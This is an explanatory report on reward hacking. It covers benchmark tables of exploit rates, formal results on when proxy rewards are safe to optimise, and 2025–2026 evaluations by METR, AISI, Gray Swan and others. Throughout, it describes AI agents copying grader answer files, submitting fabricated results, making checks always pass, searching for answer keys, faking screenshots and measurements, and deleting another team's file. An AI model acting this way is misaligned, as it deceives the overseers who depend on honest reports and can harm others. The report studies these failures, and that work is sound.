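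OpenAI's o3 had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log. It came across a file of answers meant for the grader and copied them. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small predictive model and report its accuracy. It read the script that would check its submission, saw that the script checked only for three numbers and a model file, and submitted made-up numbers with an empty file.

| Model | Tasks solved (%) | Exploit rate, standard tasks (%) | Exploit rate, harder versions (%) |
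|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | 79.5 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0 | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
| o3-mini | 82.6 | 7.1 | 13.8 |
| o4-mini | 84.8 | 8.4 | 15.2 |
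| o3 | 87.9 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2 | 13.9 | 22.3 |

Capability does not explain these rates well. Claude Opus 4.5 solved the most tasks and took no shortcuts on the standard ones, while o3 solved almost as many and took shortcuts in 11.8 percent of cases. Across the 13 models, the correlation between the two columns is only about 0.26. The share of tasks solved is an imperfect measure of capability, since a run can count as solved even if the model copied the answer. But the UK AI Security Institute has also found no clear trend with capability.

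Training method seems to matter more. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share the same architecture and initial training on text, but developers then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. V3's exploit rate was 0.6 percent (95 percent confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6), and R1-Zero's was 13.9 percent (10.0 to 18.5). The gap was similar in all four groups of tasks, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

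Reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gap, because V3 also learned from example answers that R1-Zero did not see, and these might have discouraged shortcuts. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* rightly treats the comparison as observational. It also finds that the more reasoning-focused models from each of the other three companies took shortcuts more often. For Anthropic, this depends on counting Claude 3.7 Sonnet as more reasoning-focused than the later Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is debatable. A simpler reading is that the newer, more capable model took fewer shortcuts, perhaps because Anthropic had trained it not to.

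### How difficulty changes the picture

The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* includes harder versions of its tasks, with larger datasets, tighter limits and more misleading files, but the same available shortcuts. An honest solution to the harder versions typically took 23 tool calls instead of 12. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, including the two Claude models that had started at zero. The increases for those two are too small to be statistically significant on their own, but an increase in every model is unlikely to be due to chance.

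Exploit rates also jumped as tasks were linked into longer chains, with each task depending on the one before. Rates were low for chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, and rose sharply at five. Step five is the first that the grader checks against data the model can't see, so the model can no longer confirm its own work. The benchmark's author calls this a phase transition too, but here the task changes while the agent stays the same. Chains of much simpler tasks showed a similar trend at lower rates, so length itself may also increase exploits.

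Difficulty may explain why greater capability seems to increase gaming in some cases and reduce it in others. Many tasks have a maximum reward that honest work can reach, such as full marks for passing every test. An agent that can repair the program gains no extra reward by cheating, although cheating may save it some steps, while an agent that can't repair it earns nothing unless it cheats. Greater capability can therefore reduce gaming on a task of fixed difficulty. It can increase gaming when the reward is average speed on the on-ramp, because the exploit outscores any honest driving and a more capable agent is more likely to find it.

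In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, task difficulty affected exploit rates less than training did. Harder tasks raised each model's exploit rate by 1.2 to 8.4 percentage points, while the two DeepSeek models differed by 13.3 points. Difficulty and training also seem to compound each other, since the increases were largest for the models that already took the most shortcuts. Developers tend to give a stronger agent harder work, and they may have used more reinforcement learning to make it stronger, so a low exploit rate for the old agent on the old tasks is weak evidence about the new one.

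## When a proxy reward is safe to optimise

Checking that a proxy correlates with the true reward gave little protection against gaming when Pan and colleagues tried it on their own proxies. In most cases the two were positively correlated, yet agents still gamed several of the proxies.

For a given network size, they compared two versions of the policy, one from the first 1 percent of training and one from the point where the proxy reward was highest. They ran each version 30 times and calculated the Pearson correlation between the proxy and true rewards. This statistic is 1 when the rewards rise together in a straight line, −1 when one falls in a straight line as the other rises, and 0 when there is no linear relationship. The correlation was lower for the trained version but still high. It was negative only in the on-ramp task where average speed was the proxy.

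The pairs with the highest correlation showed no gaming, and the negatively correlated pair showed the most. A low correlation is therefore a useful warning, but a positive correlation is only weak evidence that a proxy is safe to optimise.

Part of the problem is that all 30 rollouts come from the same policy and differ only by chance, whereas training compares different policies. If the policy races the boat, its higher-scoring runs may well finish faster, but none of them would show that circling in the lagoon scores even higher.

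### Ten actions

A correlation can also mislead when it covers every available option. Suppose an agent chooses once among ten actions. Nine of them score 1, 2 and so on up to 9 on both the proxy and the true measure. The tenth scores 10 on the proxy and 0 on the true measure. The correlation over all ten is 0.45, but an agent that maximises the proxy picks the tenth and gets a true score of 0. Choosing at random would give a true score of 4.5 on average.

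A higher correlation between the proxy and the true reward doesn't always make the proxy safer to optimise. If the proxy correctly scores 99 actions worth 1 to 99, but gives a worthless action 100, the correlation is 0.94 and the agent still picks the worthless action. A proxy can also be safe to optimise when the correlation is negative. If the best of ten actions scores 10 on both measures, but the proxy ranks the other nine exactly backwards, the correlation is −0.45 and maximising the proxy gives the best possible result. This is because the result depends only on which action has the highest proxy score, while correlation is an average over all the actions.

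In the original example, whether the proxy is safe depends on how hard the agent optimises it. A little optimisation would have been useful. If the agent draws two different actions at random and takes the one with the higher proxy score, it earns an average true reward of 5.3. If it draws five, the average is 4.2, because the draw includes the worthless action half the time. If it draws all ten, it always takes the worthless action and earns 0.

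### Proxies that can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied a much stronger property than correlation. Take an environment and a set of policies. The proxy and the true reward are hackable relative to that set if it contains two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

A proxy reward and a true reward are unhackable if switching to a policy with more proxy reward never lowers the true reward. The definition allows ties, so an unhackable proxy may give two policies the same reward even when one has a higher true reward.

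Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable. To increase its proxy reward, the robot must clean at least one more of the rewarded rooms, and it can give up at most the kitchen, so the owner's total cannot fall. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though it is worth less to the owner.

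This argument assumes that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose it can also choose at random whether to clean a room. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 point on both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning the kitchen every day and the attic on nine days out of ten earns an average of 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward. Cleaning only the attic is the worse plan but has the higher proxy reward, so the proxy that ignores the kitchen is now hackable.

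The same thing happens in general because the average return is linear in how often a policy does each thing. Let F_π(s, a) be the expected number of times that policy π takes action a in situation s, with later visits discounted. Then

J(π) = sum over all s and a of R(s, a) × F_π(s, a).

Each policy is thus a point whose coordinates are its visit frequencies, and a reward function rises across the space of these points like a tilted plane. Given two such planes, from any point with room to move on all sides, some step goes up on one and down on the other, unless both rise in exactly the same direction or one of them is flat.

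Skalse and colleagues prove that, in any environment with finitely many situations and actions, two rewards can be unhackable over all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random) only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. A useful unhackable proxy must therefore be equivalent to the true reward, for example the true reward with every value doubled. The same result holds when considering only policies that score nearly the best on the proxy, or only policies that are almost deterministic, because each set still contains policies that can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set.

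The result is different for a finite set of policies. For any true reward, and any finite set of policies that do not all have the same visit frequencies, there is an unhackable proxy that is not constant and does not rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. Gradually rotating the true reward until a pair of policies first ties gives such a proxy, because no pair has yet reversed order. The deterministic policies in a finite environment form such a set. But the theorem guarantees only that some proxy exists, and that proxy may do little more than remove one distinction the true reward makes between policies. In an example with two situations and two actions, making any three of the four deterministic policies tie produced a constant reward.

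Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a guarantee for only two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under their repaired reward, which is far easier to achieve than one for a larger set. The guarantee covers the comparison that matters most once training has finished, but not the policies produced during training.

Unhackability is too strict to be a practical test. Suppose the true reward gives a boat 1 point for every second of racing, and the proxy gives the same plus 0.1 for every second spent hitting targets. A boat that races for 50 seconds and drifts for 50 earns 50 points on both. Racing for 49 seconds and hitting targets for 51 raises the proxy reward to 54.1 but lowers the true reward to 49, so the rewards are hackable. Yet racing for all 100 seconds is the best policy under both, and a good training algorithm would find it.

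Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict. It also counts behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which training is unlikely to find. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes would hardly solve climate change. The four harmless proxies in Pan and colleagues' study are presumably hackable under this definition too. The theorem does rule out a proxy that is simpler than the true reward and safe whatever the agent does. Designers who use a simpler proxy have to limit the policies, limit the optimisation or check the result before using it.

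### Leaving something out

Designers often omit something from a reward because they can't measure it easily. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when an omission leads to unlimited harm. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. The proxy covers only some of the attributes. A machine keeps changing the world to raise the proxy until the proxy approaches its highest possible value.

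They illustrate the model with a content recommendation system. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, so true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. The table shows one possible path from an invented starting point, assuming no attribute can fall below zero.

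| | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation first corrects an imbalance and then creates the opposite one. It can't stop partway, because the machine can gain more revenue by giving up a little diversity as long as any remains. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process converges, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value.

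The damage depends on how low that value is. In the table, the loss from start to finish is only about 2 points. Their main theorem covers worlds in which the available resources can't make up for an unlimited loss of any attribute. In such a world, true utility eventually falls below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. They also prove that without this condition, the guarantee does not hold for some proxies.

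These assumptions do not fit Riverraid's pacifist reward, where flying well raised both measures. They better fit the COVID proxy that omits political cost, since its gains came at the expense of public support. The theorem also assumes that the proxy never changes, but a company can revise its metric when users complain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in their model, regularly updating the proxy can make the person better off.

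Adding something to a reward can be just as harmful as leaving something out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that must pass through an intermediate goal to reach the one that matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the final goal gives 1,000 points but each trip takes 10,000 steps, an average of 0.1 points per step. If the designer adds a reward of 0.2 points per step for being at the intermediate goal, the agent earns the most by staying there forever. It then never reaches the final goal, even though the added reward is tiny next to 1,000 points.

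### Why the true reward rises before it falls

In many of the earlier experiments, such as the longer Riverraid runs, optimising a proxy helped at first and did harm later. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this with the same picture of policies as points. In a finite environment, the points fill a solid shape with flat faces, and each corner is a deterministic policy. The paper measures the difference between two rewards as the angle between the directions in which they increase, ignoring any part of a reward that can't affect how policies rank. At an angle of 0, the two rewards rank every policy identically.

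Suppose a robot has up to 3 hours a day for tidying and washing floors. Its owner cares only about the floors, so the true reward is 1 point per hour of washing. The proxy gives 1 point per hour of tidying and 0.5 per hour of washing, which puts the two rewards at an angle of 63 degrees. Training that follows the steepest increase in the proxy adds half an hour of washing for every hour of tidying, so the true reward rises too. Once the robot tidies for 2 hours a day and washes for 1, it has no time left, and it can increase the proxy only by replacing washing with tidying. If it replaces all of it, the proxy rises from 2.5 to 3 and the true reward falls from 1 to 0.

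The 3-hour limit is one of the shape's flat faces. Inside the shape, a step in the proxy's direction raises the true reward whenever the angle between the two rewards is below 90 degrees. When training reaches a face, it has to move along it, and the new direction may reduce the true reward. This is more likely when the angle between the rewards is larger. It also becomes more likely with further training, because the path turns again at each new face.

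Karwowski and colleagues tested how often this happens in small artificial environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated networks of up to 512 situations. They drew pairs of random rewards and blended them to get proxies at various distances from the true reward. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. This figure can't be compared directly with Pan and colleagues' five harmful proxies out of nine, because random rewards are unlike the ones designers write, and Karwowski and colleagues counted only cases in which the true reward improved before declining.

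Their explanation leads to a rule for when to stop training. If the designer knows that the angle is at most θ, training should stop as soon as

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy reward).

The distance is how far apart the visit frequencies of successive policies are, and the length is the rate at which the proxy rises in its own direction. In the robot example, the length is 1.12 and the threshold is 1. While the robot has time to spare, the proxy rises by 1.12 per unit of distance, which is above the threshold, so training continues. Once time runs out, the rate drops to 0.35, which is below the threshold, so training stops with the true reward at its peak.

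A step that gains proxy reward faster than the threshold cannot lower any true reward within the angle θ. The rule is therefore guaranteed to prevent the decline, and it did so in every experiment. However, it can stop training too early, because it protects against every true reward that the angle allows. If the robot's owner had cared only about tidying, the rule would have stopped training at 2 points when 3 were available. In the experiments, early stopping lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

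The rule also needs a reliable value for θ. A designer who can't compute the true reward has to estimate the angle, perhaps by asking experts to judge a sample of behaviour, and the guarantee disappears if the estimate is too low. Visit frequencies are easy to calculate on a small grid, but for simulated traffic they have to come from rollouts, which can be slow and noisy. The method seems best suited to tasks where a decline in the true reward would be serious enough to justify losing much of the benefit.

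### Staying close to a reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues judge a proxy by how well it tracks the true reward under a reference policy, which is a policy the designer already has, such as a model of human driving. They think designers usually choose a proxy by imagining ordinary behaviour and looking for something that tracks the goal there. They call a proxy r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

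This definition excludes rewards that were never reasonable proxies, and it gives a clear standard for failure. It uses correlation across individual moments, whereas Pan and colleagues used correlation across whole rollouts, and this choice can affect the result. Average speed on the on-ramp correlated negatively with the true reward in Pan and colleagues' test, but positively in Laidlaw and colleagues', where the reference policy imitated human drivers.

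They then prove a lower limit on how much a new policy π improves the true reward:

[J_true(π) − J_true(ref)] / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × { [J_proxy(π) − J_proxy(ref)] / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²) }.

Here ref is the reference policy, and σ_true and σ_proxy are the standard deviations of the two rewards under it. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy's visit frequencies have moved from those of the reference policy. It is 0 if the frequencies are the same and grows quickly if the new policy often does something the reference policy rarely does.

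The ten actions show how the formula works. Let the reference policy choose each action equally often, so that r is 0.45.

| Policy | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | χ² | Guaranteed change in true reward | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at random (reference) | 5.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Draw two, take the higher proxy score | 7.3 | 5.3 | 0.4 | At least +0.4 | +0.8 |
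| Always choose the tenth action | 10 | 0 | 9 | At least −7.0 | −4.5 |

A designer can calculate the expression in curly brackets without seeing the true reward, provided that r is known. Keeping the reference policy makes it zero. A policy that makes it as large as possible therefore can't do worse than the reference policy. In training, this means maximising

J_proxy(π) − λ√χ², where λ = σ_proxy × √(1 − r²).

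The weaker the correlation, the larger the penalty for moving away.

Chatbot developers already use a related penalty, but it usually compares the actions two policies take in each situation. Over a longer task, small differences in action can add up. An insulin policy that gives slightly less at each dose differs little from the reference policy at any one moment, but the patient's blood sugar can end up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty based only on actions can guarantee that the true reward won't fall. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single answer to each prompt.

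They tested both kinds of penalty in three of Pan and colleagues' environments, as well as in a version of the tomato gridworld and on a small language model. For the language model, the proxy was a reward model with 70 million parameters and the true reward was one with 8 billion. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs with chi-squared penalties.

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on visit frequencies | Trained on true reward |
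|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,290 | −1,150 | −930 |
| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72,600 | −599,000 | −74,800 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Equivalent | Not tested |

Policies trained with the penalty on visit frequencies outperformed the reference policy in all four environments where the two penalties differ. In the traffic and glucose tasks, they achieved about 85 percent of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the COVID task, they achieved only about 11 percent, so avoiding reward hacking did not guarantee near-optimal performance.

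These figures somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because they come from whichever penalty strength gave the highest true reward. A designer who could measure the true reward well enough to choose that strength would have less need of a proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues did find that the penalty on visit frequencies worked over a fairly wide range of strengths, so a designer is more likely to guess one that works.

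The designer could instead choose λ with the formula, but the formula depends on r, and a sample can badly overestimate r. In the example with 99 honest actions and one worthless one, a designer who checks 50 random choices by the reference policy has a 60 percent chance of not seeing the worthless action. In that case the two measures agree perfectly in the sample, r appears to be 1, and the formula gives a penalty of zero. A sample can easily miss an exploit that the reference policy rarely takes, and a stronger agent may find it.

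Penalising distance from a reference policy also discourages good actions that the reference policy rarely takes. AlphaGo's Move 37 would incur a large penalty if the reference policy almost never played it, and the guarantee doesn't cover actions that the reference policy never takes. Laidlaw and colleagues construct environments in which some policy beats the reference on both the proxy and the true reward, but the formula can't guarantee any improvement. A weak correlation between the two rewards also limits the guarantee. At the same distance from the reference policy, the largest gain the formula can guarantee is more than ten times as large when r is 0.9 as when it is 0.1.

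### How much a safe objective has to contain

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider agents with no such limits. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores outcomes and ignores the actions that led to them. In one of their examples, a coding agent maintains the software for a power grid, and its reward depends on having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so a capable agent might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger them and then alter the simulator to keep passing the tests.

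Their definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. An agent that knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes is usually harmless; an untrained robot, for example, falls over. An agent that knows the world thoroughly and maximises an arbitrary objective might rearrange everything. An outcome is catastrophic on average if the expected true reward falls below a chosen safety threshold between these baselines.

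They prove that an agent which fully optimises a fixed proxy can stay above the threshold only if the proxy contains at least

D / p

bits of information about the true reward. D measures how far the threshold is above the result of maximising an arbitrary objective, and it grows as that result gets worse. The other quantity, p, is the probability that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments and taken for the easiest outcome. Dividing by p reflects the need for alternatives. Identifying one safe outcome is little use if the agent can't reach it, so the designer in effect has to supply a long list.

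The information required depends heavily on p. If true rewards lie between −1 and 1, the threshold is 0.5 and the figure for an arbitrary objective is 0.001, then D is about 4 bits. The proxy then needs about 500 megabytes of information if p is one in a billion, but only 500 kilobytes if p is one in a million. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. But their formula measures the information needed to pick out some safe outcome, which can be much less than a full description. If one outcome in a million is safe, about 20 bits are enough.

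The most doubtful assumption is that the true rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent. Learning that a blackout in one town is bad would then reveal nothing about a blackout in the next. A second version of the theorem allows groups of similar outcomes to share a reward, but still treats the groups as independent. Human preferences are much more regular than either version assumes. A reward model built on a language model has also been trained on a great deal of writing about what people want, so even a few hundred megabytes of relevant information may be attainable.

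If the assumptions held, they would support Krakovna's argument that closing loopholes one at a time does not scale. Each patch adds a little information, and a safe objective might need billions of bits. The theorem can't establish that any real task is like this, because nobody has measured p or D for one.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. Under mild conditions, however little information the designer can supply, some proxy beats the harmless baseline when optimised by some limited amount. For example, taking the better of two random draws from the ten actions earns 5.3 points, compared with 4.5 for a random choice. The theorem does not show how to find the right amount of optimisation without seeing the true reward.

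The catastrophe result applies to an agent that keeps maximising its proxy with full knowledge of the environment. Most current systems train for a limited time and then run with fixed weights. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such systems are safe. For agents that continue to learn, they suggest updating the objective as people see what the agent does, which also helped in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

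## Specification gaming by language-model agents

Krakovna's spreadsheet hardly covers language models, but many of the best-documented cases since 2025 involve them. These models now work as agents that write software, analyse data and search the web, often for hours with little supervision. Unlike the CoastRunners boat, which could only steer around a course, a coding agent can often read the tests used to grade its work, change the files around them, or look up the answer.

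### New cases since 2025

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that recent leading models were reward hacking, and it tried to prevent this by changing the instructions. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints the results. The rate of reward hacking was 80 percent with the original prompt, 80 percent with "Please do not cheat" added, 95 percent when the prompt asked the model to use only methods the task's designer likely intended, and 70 percent when it told the model that its work would help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease. These figures are all multiples of five, which suggests about 20 runs per prompt. With so few runs, differences of 10 or 15 points could easily be due to chance, but none of the prompts came close to eliminating reward hacking.

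Some agents write programs that recognise the test inputs and return the expected outputs, without solving the general problem. Others interfere with the scoring. Rogero quotes reasoning that OpenAI's models produced during training, in which a model considered making the function that checked its work always report success. This would be reward tampering by Everitt and colleagues' definition, whereas writing a program that handles only the test inputs exploits a reward that works as written.

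Agents also find existing answers that are available to them. According to Rogero, Anthropic found in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and searched for the answer key online. It succeeded twice and failed 16 times. In June, the software company Cursor had a language model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks. The reviewer judged that 63 percent of the successful repairs came from retrieving a known solution. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found both leaked solutions and gaming of the grader in its own records. Looking up an existing repair is good practice in most programming jobs, but a benchmark is supposed to measure whether the model can produce the repair itself.

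A less dramatic kind of gaming is claiming that unfinished work is done. In experiments from August 2026, researchers asked DeepSeek V4 Pro to add a dark colour scheme to a web page and take a screenshot for the user to review. The sandbox had no working browser, so the model could not take a real screenshot. In 22 of 175 runs, it supplied a mock-up without saying so. In another task, researchers restarted a run 100 times from a point near its end, and 38 times the model reported speed measurements it had never made. These cases resemble the robot hand that hovered in front of the camera, because the person judging the result sees only the report. Such behaviour also occurs outside tests. Rogero describes a study of real coding sessions by the research group Transluce, in which agents often exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work. In nearly 2 percent of the sessions,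 the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences.

### An evaluation that gaming spoiled

METR is best known for estimating a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR calculates this from the model's results on more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

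In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats such runs:

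| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

An invented example shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves two honestly, fails three and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20 percent if cheating counts as failure, 70 percent if it counts as success, and 40 percent if METR discards the five runs. The time horizon is above 16 hours only if cheating counts as success.

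Each method assumes something about what the model would have done without the shortcut. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model would never have found an honest solution, and counting cheating as success assumes that it always would have. Discarding the runs in which the model cheated assumes that those tasks were no harder for it than the rest, which is unlikely if models cheat more when they are stuck. Discarding runs also left METR with no data for GPT-5.6 Sol on several of the most informative long tasks.

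METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, but METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. Even when a model's cheating does no damage, it makes such estimates less reliable, and developers and governments use them to decide which precautions a model needs.

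METR was somewhat reassured by how visible GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehavior was. OpenAI had found and reported the problems, which suggests that it would also have noticed more dangerous tendencies. METR says it might worry more about a later model with far fewer visible problems, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

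### How often agents take a shortcut

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a count of cheating in its own cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model has to find a hidden string of characters, called the flag, in a simulated computer system. This requires breaking into parts of the system, so each task has rules about what the model may attack and how. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model broke these rules or left the task's scope to take a shortcut. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. A language model read the record of each run and marked any attempt to cheat, successful or not.

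The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports how often five models cheated over 475 runs each. The rates were 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5, 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. If the runs are independent, each rate has a margin of error of about 2 to 3 points, so the difference between the highest and lowest rates is probably real, but the three OpenAI models may not differ.

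AISI found no clear trend between cheating rates and model capability, and suspects that training methods matter more. It treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts. Asking the models about the cheating afterwards did little to help AISI find attempts, since the models described it as wrong less than half the time.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI safety company Gray Swan in December 2026, covers a wider variety of work, with 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. The tracker measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of 20 models, at 0.8 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1 percent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7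 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

The difference between 0.8 and 62.8 percent is much too large to be chance, but small differences between models mean little. Claude Opus 5.5's confidence interval, for example, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. A model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4 percent, about the same as Claude Opus 5.5, but would be unsafe only for that kind of work.

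GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate may mean that OpenAI has fixed much of what METR saw in GPT-5.6 Sol, or that the newer model behaves better when it recognises a test, as METR worried future models would. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that the earlier GPT-6 Astra attacked systems outside its assignment more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. AISI ran that test with the model's cybersecurity safeguards turned off, and another language model simulated everything the agent saw. A good score on Gray Swan's scenarios may therefore be weak evidence of how a model behaves in a hacking exercise.

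### Planting shortcuts

In most tests, researchers cannot be sure which shortcuts were available to the agent. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) solves this by planting shortcuts deliberately. An agent receives a table and must build a model that predicts one column from 50 others. The agent tries to get the best score it can on a public test set, while the researchers keep a second test set hidden.

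In one of the three tasks, the rows come from many sources, which could be individual devices. The value to predict is

value = learnable signal + device's own offset + noise.

The 50 columns contain no information about the offset. Suppose the learnable signal for a device is 10 and its offset is 3. A model that uses only the columns predicts 10. An agent can instead average the device's values in the training data, get about 13, and predict the same device almost perfectly in the public test. The hidden test contains only new devices, so the averages are useless there and an agent that takes this shortcut scores much worse than on the public test.

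In the second task, the training data contains planted near-copies of the public test rows. In the third, the labels are random coin flips, so an agent can exceed 50 percent accuracy only by cheating or by luck.

Prasad and colleagues ran seven agents 180 times each and had two language models judge the results. On average, the judges found reward hacking in 57.1 percent of runs. The rate was 82.5 percent in the task with devices and 72.5 percent in the one with near-copies, but 16.3 percent when the labels were random. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall rate, at 76.1 percent. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 20.8 percent, partly because it recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs.

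A data scientist could object that averaging a device's past values is a standard technique, and a sensible one if the same devices will appear again. In half of the runs, the instructions asked only for a high public score, so an agent that used the averages in those runs arguably did what it was told.

Unclear instructions can explain only a small part of the result. In the other half of the runs, the prompt explicitly warned against duplicates, overlap between training and test data, and similar shortcuts, but the rate of reward hacking fell by only 6.2 points, from 60.2 to 54.0 percent. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24.4 points, so it understood the warning at least some of the time, whereas DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8.3 points. Most agents also named the shortcut or questioned their method in the large majority of the runs that both judges called reward hacking.

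In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts that benchmark designers had left by accident. They took 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks and told agents to look for ways to pass the verifier without solving the task as intended. After more than 40,000 trials and a second round on the 395 most promising tasks, they confirmed that agents could game 331 of the 1,860, or about 18 percent. The true number may be higher, since the agents could have missed some exploits. In the most common kind of exploit, the submitted program passed every test but contained no real logic.

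These results show how many opportunities exist, but not how often an agent would take one without being told to. The models also differed in how often they followed the instruction. In the second round, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task legitimately in 1,027 of 2,462 runs, compared with 38 of 2,163 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Why the rates cannot be compared

GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs in AISI's tests and 50.0 percent in BaitBench. When Bercovich and colleagues told it to look for exploits, it succeeded in 61 percent of runs in their second round. The tests differ in almost every respect that could affect the result, so none of these figures is the model's true rate of gaming.

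| Test | What the agent has to do | Source of the shortcut | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Find a flag within stated rules | Whatever the agent finds | Any attempt to cheat |
| Prasad and colleagues | Maximise a public score | Researchers planted it | A final solution that relies on it |
| Bercovich and colleagues | Pass the verifier without doing the task | Flaws in existing benchmarks | A successful exploit |
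| Gray Swan | Complete ordinary tasks | Built into 25 scenarios | Cheating, averaged over scenarios |

A test that plants an easy shortcut in every task tends to produce higher rates of gaming than one in which shortcuts are rare or hard to find. The rates also depend on what each test counts as gaming. AISI counts a failed attempt to find the answer, while BaitBench's judges were told to ignore an agent that read the test labels if its final solution did not exploit them. The ranking of developers can also change from one test to another. The Claude models had the lowest rates in AISI's tests, but an earlier Claude model had the highest in BaitBench.

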